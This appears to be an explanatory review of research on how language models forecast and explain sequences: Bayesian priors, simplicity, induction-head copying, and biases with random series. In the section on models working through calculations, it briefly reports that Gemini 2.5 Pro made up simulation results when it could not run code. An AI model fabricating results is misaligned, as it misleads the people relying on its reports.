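Seeing a pattern in a short random sequence need not be an error. If one in 100 of the sequences a forecaster meets alternates strictly, starting with heads, and the rest come from fair coins, then alternation is the right explanation for 72% of the HTHTHTHT sequences. The other 28% arise by chance, and an experimenter who flips only fair coins will see only that kind. The forecaster's answer reveals its prior, and whether that prior is a good one depends on where the sequences come from.

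This defence doesn't apply if the forecaster knows that the coin is fair, because then there is no reason to expect alternation, however neat the flips look. It also stops applying after a single repeat, such as two heads in a row, because that rules out strict alternation.

One reason to give alternation a prior as high as 1 in 100 is that it is a simple rule. We can halve a rule's prior for every extra bit (a single yes-or-no choice) needed to describe it. The rule "HHTHTTTH, in exactly that order" fits its own eight flips perfectly, but listing eight arbitrary flips takes eight bits. That divides the rule's prior by 256, which cancels the advantage of a perfect fit. "Alternate" is equally short for eight flips or 800, so every further flip that fits doubles its odds relative to a fair coin.

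This way of assigning priors goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. No computer can apply it exactly, but Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, 2024) propose a version of it as a standard for how a model should handle prompts unlike its training data. They also trained small networks from scratch on strings that obey two rules at once. In one set, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, learned the easier rule before it learned the combination.

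The same experiments also show that "simple" is hard to define. Another set of strings followed a rule that is easy to state: each had to begin with b and contain an even number of a's. When a prompt began with a instead, the transformer produced an even number only 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance, although its results varied widely between training runs. An LSTM, an older type of network, did so 86% of the time. Which rules are simple evidently depends on the network. Unless researchers measure simplicity independently, they can call whatever a model learns easily "simple", and the explanation then rules out very little.

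Mészáros and colleagues cite work by Goldblum and others showing that even language models with random weights favour sequences with short descriptions. These models have not been trained on any human text, so at least part of the preference cannot be inherited from it.

### Continuing series of numbers

*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known application of this idea to forecasting. It writes a series of numbers as text and has a language model continue it, without training it on the task.

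Much of the work was in formatting the numbers. GPT-3, OpenAI's main model before ChatGPT, split the number 42235630 into the tokens 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit could change the whole split. The researchers therefore put spaces between the digits, so that each became its own token, and commas between the values. They also dropped the decimal points, so 1.23 followed by 12.3, written to two decimal places, became "1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0". Meta's Llama 2 already gave each digit its own token, and adding spaces made its forecasts worse. For a single forecast, the researchers took the median of 20 sampled continuations. Across three collections of real series, this method had the lowest or second-lowest average error, even compared with methods trained on those series.

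Gruver and colleagues attribute this success partly to a preference for simple rules, such as "square the position" for the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16. To test GPT-3 for this preference, they generated values of x + cos(x) with added noise. They then used a program to search for formulas that fitted the first 70% of the points, and kept five of increasing complexity, from a straight line, which misses the wave, to a formula with nested sines and cosines. GPT-3 gave the highest probability to a continuation from a formula that balanced simplicity and fit.

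A preference for simple rules predicts this result, but the result is weak evidence for it. The test used one function and five formulas, and the balanced formula also extrapolated well. Any good forecaster would therefore have rated that formula's continuation highly, whatever made the forecaster good. Oddly, GPT-3 had trouble producing good continuations for this kind of series, even though it recognised them.

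Gruver and colleagues also credit a bias towards repetition for the models' good forecasts. A model can continue 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6 with 1.0 by copying the earlier value, which requires no knowledge of arithmetic. Many real series repeat by season, so copying alone could explain some of the good forecasts. Zhou and Yu later tested this possibility.

The models in the study are now several generations old, but its results suggest that a newer model can be better at finding a rule without being better at estimating how far to trust it. GPT-4 continued noise-free patterns much better than GPT-3, but its forecasts of real, noisy series were worse and its uncertainty estimates were less accurate. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the way GPT-4 splits numbers into tokens, and probably also to its training on human feedback. The chat versions of Llama 2 also tended to forecast worse than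 the base versions.

GPT-4o's forecasts of stock returns are perhaps the hardest result for this explanation to account for. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, it kept extrapolating even when returns mostly alternated between high and low, which is one of the simplest patterns possible. After 12 months of data, a Bayesian forecaster would miss the alternation only if it had a very strong prior that returns continue.

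### Testing for coherence without knowing the prior

Researchers rarely know a model's prior, and they could explain almost any single forecast by assuming a suitable one. Several tests avoid this problem by checking whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another.

One such test uses the fact that Bayesian forecasters cannot expect their forecasts to drift. With a Beta(7, 3) prior, the chance of heads is 70%. A head would raise it to 8/11, or 72.7%, and a tail would lower it to 7/11, or 63.6%. Weighted by their probabilities of 70% and 30%, the two new forecasts average exactly 70%. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and it holds for every prior about a coin with a fixed bias. If a model's forecasts had this property, they would behave as though they came from an implicit prior about a hidden quantity, even though training never specified one. *From Drift to Coherence*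 (2026) discusses this possibility.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes tested whether models' forecasts drift as the models continue a series of coin flips. Most models passed when the continuation was half as long as the original series, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they deviated significantly over longer continuations. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the series consisted of draws from a bell curve instead. A biased prior cannot explain these failures, but an expectation that the process might change could.

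Another test is to shuffle the data. The order of flips from a fixed coin carries no information, but language models often change their forecasts anyway. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that this doesn't refute the Bayesian account, and that researchers should measure how much it reduces accuracy. In their tests, forecasts were closer to Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies, especially with few observations. After three heads in a row, for example, the raw frequency implies that heads is certain, while a flat prior gives 80%. This is decent evidence that models have something like a prior, since a forecaster who only counted would match the frequencies.

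Imran, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how closely base models follow Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs on new evidence. Across five model families, the larger and more capable models followed it more closely. In Gupta and colleagues' coin-flip study, by contrast, size brought no clear benefit in a family of models with up to 12 billion weights, and the largest often did worse than the smaller ones. The two studies measured different things, so both results could be right.

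Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for contradictions in models' probabilities that a bettor could exploit. If someone gives two mutually exclusive outcomes chances of 60% and 50%, a bettor can sell them a bet on each, with a payout of 1, for a total of 1.10 and never pay back more than 1. The researchers asked three models for sets of related probabilities about future events. When each question had its own chat, in almost every comparison more than half of the sets contained an exploitable contradiction. When the questions shared a chat, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Google's open model Gemma 4 31B.

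Random variation between answers may explain some of the contradictions across chats, but the contradictions are still evidence against the idea that a model brings one fixed prior to every prompt. A prior measured with one prompt may not apply to another.

### Combining noisy cues

If models mostly update well, they should also give more weight to reliable information than to unreliable information. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested this in December 2025 with methods from research on human perception. Nine models estimated quantities such as the position of a marker on a line. In three of the four tasks they received a text description, an image or both. When two cues have independent errors, the best weighted average uses

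weight on text = (1/text variance) / (1/text variance + 1/image variance)

If the image estimates have four times the variance of the text estimates, text should get 80% of the weight.

The models also saw their earlier trials, so they could learn a prior from the sequence. Llama 4 Maverick's estimates shifted towards the middle of the range, as people's do. A Bayesian would make the same shift when given a noisy measurement, and its effect is opposite to that of overreacting to the latest value.

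The researchers then made five changes that should lead a Bayesian to rely more on the prior, such as blurring the image or showing a longer history. For each change in each of three tasks, a model gained a point if its reliance on the prior didn't fall, lost a point if it did, and scored zero if the model had almost stopped using the new information. The published scores add up to a positive total for all nine models on a scale from −15 to 15, ranging from 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 11.9 for GPT-5 Mini. The scoring is generous because it ignores the size of the shift, and because one of the five changes was an explicit instruction to "behave like a Bayesian observer".

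GPT-5 Mini had the top score, but it weighed the evidence badly in a task about distances in a maze. Its error was about 20 times larger with the image than with the text, which it read almost perfectly. The best combination would have nearly ignored the image, but GPT-5 Mini still let it affect the answer. A poor prior doesn't explain this mistake in weighing the evidence. Llama 4 Maverick did better than the best weighted average, probably by combining the cues more flexibly.

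### When models can work through the calculation

In most of these tests, the model can't reason before it answers. Filbry and colleagues compared models that could reason first with models that couldn't, using an invented science task. Each prompt described eight protein classes, a prior over them, and six possible experiments, with the exact probabilities of each experiment's results for each class. The model chose experiments one at a time and updated its beliefs after each result.

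Without reasoning, all five models tested ended up giving the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. The newer models often picked the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results when it couldn't run code, but wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian when it could.

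These results show that models can apply Bayes' rule when the prompt supplies the hypotheses, the prior and the probabilities. A row of coin flips or monthly returns supplies none of these, so the model must propose the candidate rules itself. In the closest test of that, a game of Twenty Questions, the models proposed their own candidate animals, and the researchers checked whether each model's beliefs were consistent with its own judgments of the answers. Reasoning helped there too, but even Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent only for about the first ten questions.

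## The case that language models copy earlier stretches and favour recent values

A language model could appear to expect trends without having any expectation about them. Text often repeats names, stock phrases, lines of code and rows of tables. When the latest words match an earlier passage, whatever followed that passage is often a good guess for what comes next, so training on next-token prediction rewards copying. Under the copying explanation, models do the same with numbers and also give recent values more weight than old ones. They could do both without human psychology or an estimate of the rule behind the sequence.

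### How a transformer copies

Transformers contain many attention heads, which weight the earlier positions in a text and bring forward information from those with the most weight. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls the ones that copy "induction heads" and defines them by a test on random tokens. If token B followed token A earlier in the sequence and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

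*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that two layers of the network are enough to copy an earlier stretch. For example, if the prompt is 3, 7, 2, 9, 3, 7, 2, with one token per number, copying gives 9 as the next number.

1. A head in the first layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of the 9 now also holds the information that a 2 came before.
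2. The current token is 2, so the induction head in the second layer gives most weight to positions where a 2 came before. The only one is the position of the 9, and the head raises the probability of 9.

After 9 is added to the sequence, the same steps produce 3, then 7, then 2. They would also copy a list of surnames.

In small models, induction heads appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning sharply improves, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The mechanism is more complex in larger models, but the principle is the same.

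Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, looked for copying in eight language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each prompt listed 500 common words in random order and then repeated a word from the middle. Five of the models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed it the first time. The researchers then switched off induction heads, starting with the strongest. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the probability of the following word was 4.3% with one head off and 1.4% with 100 off. Switching off other heads at random usually increased the copying. So induction heads do contribute to it, although even 4% is a mild tendency. (One repeated word is also weak evidence that a whole list is about to repeat.)

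Induction heads seem to matter more when the sequence has a structure to learn. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), two small models predicted synthetic token sequences no better than chance without their induction heads. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse without them but stayed above chance, so it must also have had some other method.

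### What copying predicts

Numbers in real series rarely repeat exactly, so *Context Parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) uses a version of copying that accepts near matches. The algorithm compares the last few values with every earlier stretch of the same length, chooses the closest, and copies everything that came after it. If the forecast needs to be longer, the algorithm repeats the copy.

In the example above, with stretches of three values, the last stretch is 3, 7, 2. The algorithm ignores stretches that overlap it, which leaves two candidates. The first, 3, 7, 2, has a distance of zero. The second, 7, 2, 9, has a distance of

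√((7 − 3)² + (2 − 7)² + (9 − 2)²) = √90 ≈ 9.5

The algorithm chooses the first and repeats 9, 3, 7, 2 as its forecast for as long as required. Copying forecasts a periodic series like this one without error.

Copying fails on a trend. If the series is 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and the method matches stretches of two values, the closest earlier match to the final 10, 12 is 6, 8, which was followed by 10, 12. The method therefore forecasts 10, 12, 10, 12, whereas the trend would give 14, 16, 18, 20. Pure copying can only forecast values already in the series, so it can continue a trend only if the series lists changes instead of levels. A steady rise then appears as +2, +2, +2. The stock returns that Chen and colleagues gave to GPT-4o were changes of this kind.

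On a random walk, the algorithm finds an earlier time when the walk was at about the same level and copies the step that came next. The copied step doesn't help predict the coming one, so the forecasts don't consistently lean towards the recent direction. Their average squared error is roughly twice that of the best forecast, because it includes the variance of both the copied step and the real one.

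Copying shouldn't cause overreaction on a long AR(1) series either. If the last value was 50 and ρ is 0.2, earlier values near 50 were followed on average by about 10, so copied forecasts average about 10 too. Noise in these forecasts would make the error-on-revision coefficient negative, but the persistence they imply is close to the true value.

So the overreaction must come from the extra weight on recent values. A forecaster that always repeats the last value has an implied persistence of 1 on every series, and one that goes halfway from the long-run mean to the last value has an implied persistence of 0.5. GPT-4o's forecasts look much more like these than like those of a model that copies earlier stretches, which would have picked up the alternation in some of Chen and colleagues' simulated returns.

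Some evidence suggests that language models favour recent tokens in general. Three of the four model families in Bajaj and colleagues' study gave slightly higher probabilities to words near the end of the list. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary language models with 1.7 billion parameters copied a random sequence less well the further back the original was, which gives nearby matches an advantage. Neither experiment involved forecasting numbers, so it is still a conjecture that the same tendency explains the weight GPT-4o puts on the latest return.

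### Forecasters that never trained on prose

Time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on many numerical series to forecast new ones, are a useful comparison for language models. Amazon's Chronos is especially close to a language model. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) points out that it uses a language-model architecture, T5, but its input is numbers sorted into bins, with no natural language. If such a model has a forecasting habit, that habit doesn't require reading human opinions about trends.

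Zhang and Gilpin tested their copying algorithm against Chronos and five other foundation models on 135 simulated chaotic systems. Such systems follow fixed equations with no randomness, but tiny differences in the starting point grow quickly. Each method received 512 values and predicted the next 300, from 20 starting points per system. Copying had the lowest error, and its forecasts came closest to the long-run distribution of the real values. Chronos did best among the transformers, probably because it often copies too.

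The researchers then tried four other kinds of series, two simulated and two measured. The table gives the average absolute error over 50 steps for copying and for three of the foundation models.

| Series | Copying | Chronos | TimesFM | Moirai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow (simulated) | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.510 | 0.382 |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.723 | 0.684 |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.196 | 0.213 |
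| Coupled oscillators (simulated) | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.624 | 0.004 |

For turbulence and heart recordings, the gaps are small compared with the variation between trials. Still, an algorithm with no training did strikingly well. But systems that keep returning to similar states are about the best case for copying, and the result wouldn't carry over to series with nothing to copy.

TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt (a later variant of Chronos) often failed by settling quickly on the average of the series while the real values kept oscillating. Chronos itself beat the copying algorithm when it had little data. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that it did so because it continues the local trend well. If they are right, a model can learn to extend trends without training on any text about them.

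Their results also complicate the case for learning from the sequence. The more data a copier has, the closer its best match. For chaotic systems, the error of the next-step forecast falls roughly in proportion to

L^(−1/d)

where L is the length of the series and d is the fractal dimension of the set of states the system passes through. When d is 2, a series four times as long halves the error. Earlier researchers had found a similar steady improvement in language models. Forecasts that get better as the sequence grows are therefore not enough to show that a model is working out the rule.

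### How training decides between hedging and committing

Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, explain the collapse to the average by the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They gave three models a series of 0s and 1s, each drawn at random with probability one half. For a forecast y between 0 and 1, the expected errors are

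squared error: ½y² + ½(1 − y)²

absolute error: ½y + ½(1 − y) = ½

The squared error is lowest at y = ½, the mean. TimesFM is trained with squared error, and its forecasts moved towards ½. The absolute error is the same for every y from 0 to 1, because all of these values are medians. Chronos-Bolt is trained with a loss of this type, but its forecasts also moved towards the middle.

Chronos trains with cross-entropy, which rewards a model for giving the right probability to each possible outcome. Chronos put nearly all its probability on 0 and 1, split almost equally, so each forecast was either 0 or 1. When the 0s and 1s alternated in a regular pattern, all three models gave similar forecasts.

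Language models also train with cross-entropy, so a single sampled continuation will look as decisive on a random series as on a patterned one, even if the model's probabilities are correct.

Copying can also create a false trend. Yu and colleagues gave Chronos a wave that grew towards the middle of the series and then faded. The small waves at the end resembled those at the beginning, where the wave had been growing, so Chronos copied the growth and forecast a rise. Chronos-Bolt spread its attention more widely, gave more weight to recent values and correctly continued the decline. When the researchers removed the growing part, Chronos also forecast the decline correctly. On a plain repeating wave, however, Chronos was almost exact and Chronos-Bolt made small errors.

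The same study found that Chronos also preferred simple continuations. The researchers gave it a straight line or a single wave, then compared the probability of a plain continuation with that of one containing extra waves. They measured the difference in complexity by the number of bits needed to describe the extra waves. The largest version of Chronos preferred the plain continuation more consistently than smaller versions did. Since the plain continuation was also the correct one, the largest model may simply forecast better, but either way the preference doesn't depend on text.

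### What these models can't show about language models

It is unclear whether models trained on numbers overreact as much as people do. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, report that Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 overestimate the persistence of AR(1) series, but their measure makes overreaction hard to judge. They gave the models 200 values, asked for the next 200, and estimated persistence from the forecasts themselves. In their illustration, the forecasts were nearly flat and close to zero except at the highest persistence, 0.98. A good forecaster should produce roughly the same thing so far ahead. When the forecasts are almost flat, the estimate depends on tiny movements and is a poor guide to how much weight the model gives the last observed value. Bini and colleagues avoided this problem by using the regression from the human experiments,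 and found that smaller language models overestimated persistence.

Jander and colleagues also tested random walks with a slight upward or downward drift, and TimesFM-2.5's forecasts continued the drift too weakly. But the drift was at most a twentieth of the typical random step, which is hard to detect from 200 values, so some underestimation was reasonable.

Even a clear bias in these models could have more than one cause. Real series of sales, traffic or temperatures are often persistent, so a model could learn from them to expect persistence. That would be a prior acquired from data, not a side effect of copying. Jander and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data might explain their findings.

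The models also differ from language models in that many process numbers in blocks of several values and most train with a different loss. Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *The Language of Time*, argue that numerical series resemble language more than one might expect. They sorted 38,000 short stretches into 32 typical shapes and found that a few shapes were very common and most were rare, in about the same proportions as words. This makes it more plausible that the same machinery suits both numbers and text, but it isn't evidence that the two kinds of model forecast in the same way. A language model may well have both a general tendency to copy and a tendency, learned from people, to extend trends.

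### Testing copying in language models directly

Gruver and colleagues suggested that a bias towards repetition helps language models continue periodic series, and that their ability to do arithmetic helps them continue trends. *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?* (Zhou and Yu, 2024) was an early test of both ideas. Zhou and Yu asked four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to find the part of a series that broke its pattern.

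To test repetition, the researchers added a little noise to periodic series, which kept the wave but stopped the digits from repeating exactly. If the models relied on repeated tokens, the noise should have hurt performance much more when the series was given as text than as a chart. Performance fell by similar amounts in both formats, and the drop with text was often not significant. To test arithmetic, the researchers put wrong sums in the prompt. This reduced the models' accuracy on five-digit addition to 12%, but they found anomalies about as well as before.

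Zhou and Yu reject both hypotheses. Their first test is evidence against exact copying, but only weak evidence against an algorithm that looks for the nearest match, since a bit of noise hardly changes which stretch is nearest. The second test may have taught the models to write down wrong sums without affecting their ability to add. Finding an anomaly is also a different task from forecasting, and may not need exact sums.

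Another of their tests bears on whether models inherit human tendencies. People notice a sudden reversal more easily than a gradual acceleration, but the models detected subtle accelerations about as well as ordinary breaks in a trend.

More recent work supports a looser kind of matching. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, trained small transformers on sequences where each token depends on the few before it. The induction circuits in these models also used partial matches, with a weight that grew exponentially with the number of matching positions. For example, the sequence 3, 7, 2, 9, 3, 7, 2 ends in 7, 2. One earlier pair matches in both positions and is followed by 9, while the other four match in neither. If each matching position multiplies a pair's weight by 4, the full match has a weight of 16 and the others 1 each, so 9 gets a probability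 of 16/20, or 80%. If the multiplier is 20, 9 gets 99%, which is nearly pure copying.

D'Angelo and colleagues also found that a marker at the start of the sequence lets the circuit add imaginary observations, like the imaginary flips in a Beta prior. With one imaginary observation of each outcome, the circuit's forecast exactly matches the Bayesian forecast from a flat prior. Copying machinery can therefore do Bayesian learning, at least in small models and for rules of this kind, and the copying and Bayesian explanations partly describe the same thing at different levels.

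Copying and following a rule give the most clearly different predictions when the rule leads to values that have not appeared before. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) reports that time-series foundation models fail surprisingly at continuing exponential growth, and attributes such failures to pattern matching. We would expect these failures from copying, although the way Chronos rescales its input also makes unbounded trends difficult. In Gruver and colleagues' study, however, GPT-4 continued noise-free mathematical patterns well, so at least some language models can do more than copy values they have already seen.

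## What models do when the sequence has no pattern

A random sequence contains no rule to learn, so any structure in a model's answer must come from the model or the wording of the question. Researchers have asked models to produce random sequences, predict their next item and explain them. Studies often treat these as one task, but a model can fail at one and succeed at another. For example, a model asked for random coin flips may strictly alternate heads and tails, yet still answer correctly that the next flip of a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

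Producing a sequence and predicting how one continues are more similar for a language model than for a person, because the model uses the same next-token probabilities for both, but the two prompts still set different tasks.

### Producing a random sequence

For *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, researchers asked OpenAI's models of 2023 to simulate a coin with a stated chance of tails. They collected 200 sequences of 50 flips at each of 13 settings. GPT-3.5's share of tails roughly followed the stated chance, but it varied too little from one sequence to the next, and the longest runs were too short. A simple formula reproduced part of both errors:

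chance of tails = 2p − share of tails in the last five flips

Here p is the stated chance, and the result is kept between 0 and 1. If the coin is fair and four of the last five flips were tails, the formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.8, or a 20% chance of tails. The formula describes a strong version of the gambler's fallacy, and the researchers adapted it from a theory that attributes the fallacy in humans to short memory.

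The models also behaved in ways the formula doesn't capture. When the stated chance of tails was exactly 50%, they mostly repeated "heads, tails", but they did not do this at 49% or 51%. GPT-4 kept the share of tails even closer to the stated chance than GPT-3.5 did. The versions of ChatGPT often ended up repeating tails without a break when tails was the likelier outcome.

*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* compares models with people more directly. A fair coin flipped eight times has seven chances to switch between heads and tails, and switches 3.5 times on average. Most of the models averaged about five switches, or 71% of the chances, compared with about 60% for people. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4 often alternated strictly. GPT-3.5 was the exception. It produced tails more often than heads and occasionally produced long runs.

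The study also measured how well a regression could predict the eighth flip from the previous seven. With a fair coin, the best guess is always 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. Human sequences are nearly as hard to predict, since the best known method only reduces the error to slightly above 0.24. Llama 3's error was 0.149, so its flips were much easier to predict than people's. Llama 3.1's was 0.248, which is closer to a fair coin than people get. These two versions of one model differ so much that it makes little sense to ask whether language models in general are more or less random than humans.

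Some evidence from the same study fits the inheritance explanation of the excess switching better than the copying one. Searches of large text collections found hardly any long sequences of coin flips. Where the letters H and T did appear in a row, an H followed another H 62% to 81% of the time, so copying that text would produce too few switches. The models also switched too often when the prompt described patients in a trial or steps in a random walk, so they seem to have learned a general idea of what randomness looks like.

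Other results fit the inheritance explanation less well. When Llama 3 wrote its flips without spaces, its switching rate fell from 65% to 38%, below a fair coin's 50%. People start with heads 87% of the time if the instructions mention heads first, and 67% if they mention tails first. A small Qwen model showed the opposite effect, starting with heads 47% of the time when heads was mentioned first and 91% when tails was.

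### Newer models and the effect of tuning

Later models have not obviously improved. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 probability distributions. When a model wrote all 1,000 in one reply, the median model passed a statistical test on one of the 15 distributions, and the best passed on six. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models passed on none.

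With 1,000 draws, these tests are strict. A model simulating a coin that lands heads 70% of the time would fail if its share of heads was off by about four percentage points, so the pass rates don't measure how large the errors were. The difference between the two methods is more informative. In separate requests, a model starts from the same probabilities every time and keeps returning the most probable answers. In a single reply, it can see its earlier numbers and balance them. Someone with the gambler's fallacy would do the same, and the tests would not penalise it. They check only how often each value occurs, not the order, so strictly alternating heads and tails would pass as a fair coin.

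Models can sample poorly even when they give the correct probabilities. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), reviewing earlier work, describes models that state the correct mix of moves in a strategy game and then choose moves unevenly. The paper names post-training, the training that follows pretraining, as a key cause.

The best evidence that instruction tuning makes models' random choices less even comes from *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026). Ansari asked open models for a random whole number in a range and calculated the probability they assigned to every number in it, which avoids the sampling noise of earlier studies. In all 15 cases where both a base model and its instruction-tuned version gave usable answers, the tuned version's probabilities were less even. Ansari measured unevenness as the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely, which can't exceed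 0.967 for numbers from 1 to 30. Google's Gemma 3 4B went from 0.135 before tuning to 0.966 after, with practically all its probability on 17.

Some of the tuned models' choices resemble people's. Psychologists who asked people for a number from 0 to 9 found that 28% chose 7, and 7 was also usually the tuned models' most common choice between 1 and 10. But the tuned models almost never chose multiples of 10, which the psychologists' account of human choices doesn't predict. The base models didn't avoid those numbers at all.

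If models had simply learned these habits from human writing, the base models should have shown them most clearly. Tuning may have added the preferences of the people who judged the answers, or it may just have taught the models to commit to one good answer, which is usually what a user wants. Ansari's results don't show which explanation is right, and the comparison is imperfect because the base models' prompts included two worked examples. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a chat model's random choices as direct evidence of what it learned from text. These choices differ enough between models that *FLIPS* (2026) proposes identifying models by their pseudo-random output.

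### Predicting the next outcome

Direct tests of the gambler's fallacy tend to make the right answer easy to recognise. Bini and colleagues asked models for the probability of tails after 150 tosses of an "unbiased coin", the last of which was heads. A model can answer 50% from textbook knowledge, which shows that it can state the rule but not that its forecasts follow the rule when the prompt doesn't mention fairness. The question also specifies only one head, so it barely tests how a model responds to a streak.

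The form of the question also matters, at least for people. Van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Replication Report* that naming the next outcome and giving its probability are fundamentally different kinds of prediction. People tended to predict a reversal in both, and more strongly after longer streaks. A test of models that uses only one question format and one previous outcome could easily miss such a pattern.

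Gupta and colleagues measured token probabilities in sentence completions and found that models gave heads a higher probability after seeing more heads. That was the right direction, because the coin's odds were unknown. When asked to produce coin flips, however, most models tend to switch between heads and tails more often than chance. People show a similar contrast, depending on whether they know the underlying rate, and Rabin's urn model explains both behaviours with one mistaken belief. The same belief might explain the language models' behaviour, but these experiments can't show that it does, because they changed both the task and the information given about the coin.

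Gambling experiments test only indirectly how models handle sequences with no pattern. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, play a slot machine that paid three times the bet with a probability of 30%, so the models lost an average of 10% of the bet each round. When the models could choose their bets, they increased the share of their money that they bet by an average of 28% after a win and 58% after a loss.

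The measure behind these figures counts every fall as zero, so it is positive even for a player who ignores the past. A positive figure therefore doesn't by itself show a response to streaks. Suppose a player bets either 10% or 20% of the balance, chosen at random with equal probability each round. The share doubles from one round to the next a quarter of the time and otherwise stays the same or falls, so the average "rise" is 25%, whatever the result of the previous round.

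The larger figure after losses is more suggestive, but a loss shrinks the balance, so an unchanged bet becomes a larger share of it. And a player may bet more after losing to win the money back, without believing that a win is due. Half of the prompts also included a passage about hidden patterns. The experiment is better evidence about risk-taking than about what the models expected the machine to do.

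*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a hint of hot-hand belief, but the evidence has similar problems. GPT-4.1, playing a person of middling wealth, bet about $30 after two or more wins and $25 after losses. However, winning left the model with more money to bet, and the probability of winning on one of the study's slot machines rose during play. A cleaner test would leave out money and, like Rao and Hastie, present the same streak with different descriptions of its source and ask for a probability.

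### Explaining a series of numbers

The clearest failures come from the third task, which is from *The Idola Tribus of AI* (Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues, 2025). The title comes from the philosopher Francis Bacon, who wrote that people suppose more order in the world than they find. The researchers showed five models the first five numbers of each of 724 series and asked each model to "explain the regularity" in one sentence.

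The series ranged from perfectly regular to random. Arithmetic series add a fixed amount at each step, and geometric series multiply by a fixed number. In what the paper calls difference series, such as 4, 7, 11, 16, 22, the gaps grow by a fixed amount. Three more groups followed the same rules, except that one number in each series was too high or too low by 1. The last two groups were random whole numbers from 1 to 99 and series that rose by a random amount from 1 to 10 at each step.

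OpenAI's o3, one of the five models, also judged all the explanations. An explanation passed if it didn't contradict the numbers, even if it wasn't the rule that had generated them. "This is random" also passed for every group except the three perfectly regular ones. A repeat of the experiment used a prompt that let the model answer that the series was random if it found no significant regularity. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed.

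| Kind of series | Number of series | Five-model average, first prompt | Five-model average, "random" allowed | o3, first prompt | o3, "random" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Geometric | 81 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Difference | 100 | 85 | 88 | 99 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, one error | 81 | 42 | 54 | 52 | 67 |
| Geometric, one error | 81 | 34 | 45 | 56 | 69 |
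| Difference, one error | 100 | 42 | 52 | 64 | 84 |
| Random, rising | 100 | 35 | 56 | 66 | 85 |
| Random | 100 | 27 | 78 | 52 | 94 |

On random series, o3 did best with the first prompt, but even then it gave an acceptable answer only 52% of the time. One of its failures was on 54, 74, 24, 5, 23. Its rule was to reverse the digits of the previous number, then alternately add and subtract 29. This gives the correct second number, 45 + 29 = 74, but the third would be 47 − 29 = 18, not 24.

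Even the successes can be less impressive than they look. For 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 was scored as successful for finding two interwoven series, one falling by 27 and the other rising by 24. The rule fits, but it needs two starting values and two step sizes to reproduce five numbers, so it is hardly shorter than the list. The second series has only two numbers, and any two numbers fit a constant step. The first has three evenly spaced numbers, which would happen by chance in about one in 200 random sequences. A forecaster who prefers simple rules would probably still call the whole sequence random.

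### How much of the failure comes from the question

The first prompt presupposed a regularity. When the second prompt allowed "random" as an answer, the average share of random series that the models called random rose from 13% to 76%. It rose from 0% to 86% for Llama 3.3 and from 5% to 83% for GPT-4.1. Most of the failures on random series therefore depended on the wording, so the headline result is weak evidence of how these models would treat the same numbers if asked a neutral question.

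An older paper, *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, supports this. It asked GPT-3.5 whether coin flips came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. The model was confident that short sequences were random, even when they were the beginning of a repeating pattern, but switched abruptly to "non-random" after enough repetitions. The paper takes this abrupt switch as a sign that the model selects one hypothesis instead of averaging over several. But averaging can also look abrupt. In the alternation example, belief in the rule rose from 14% to 98% over eight flips.

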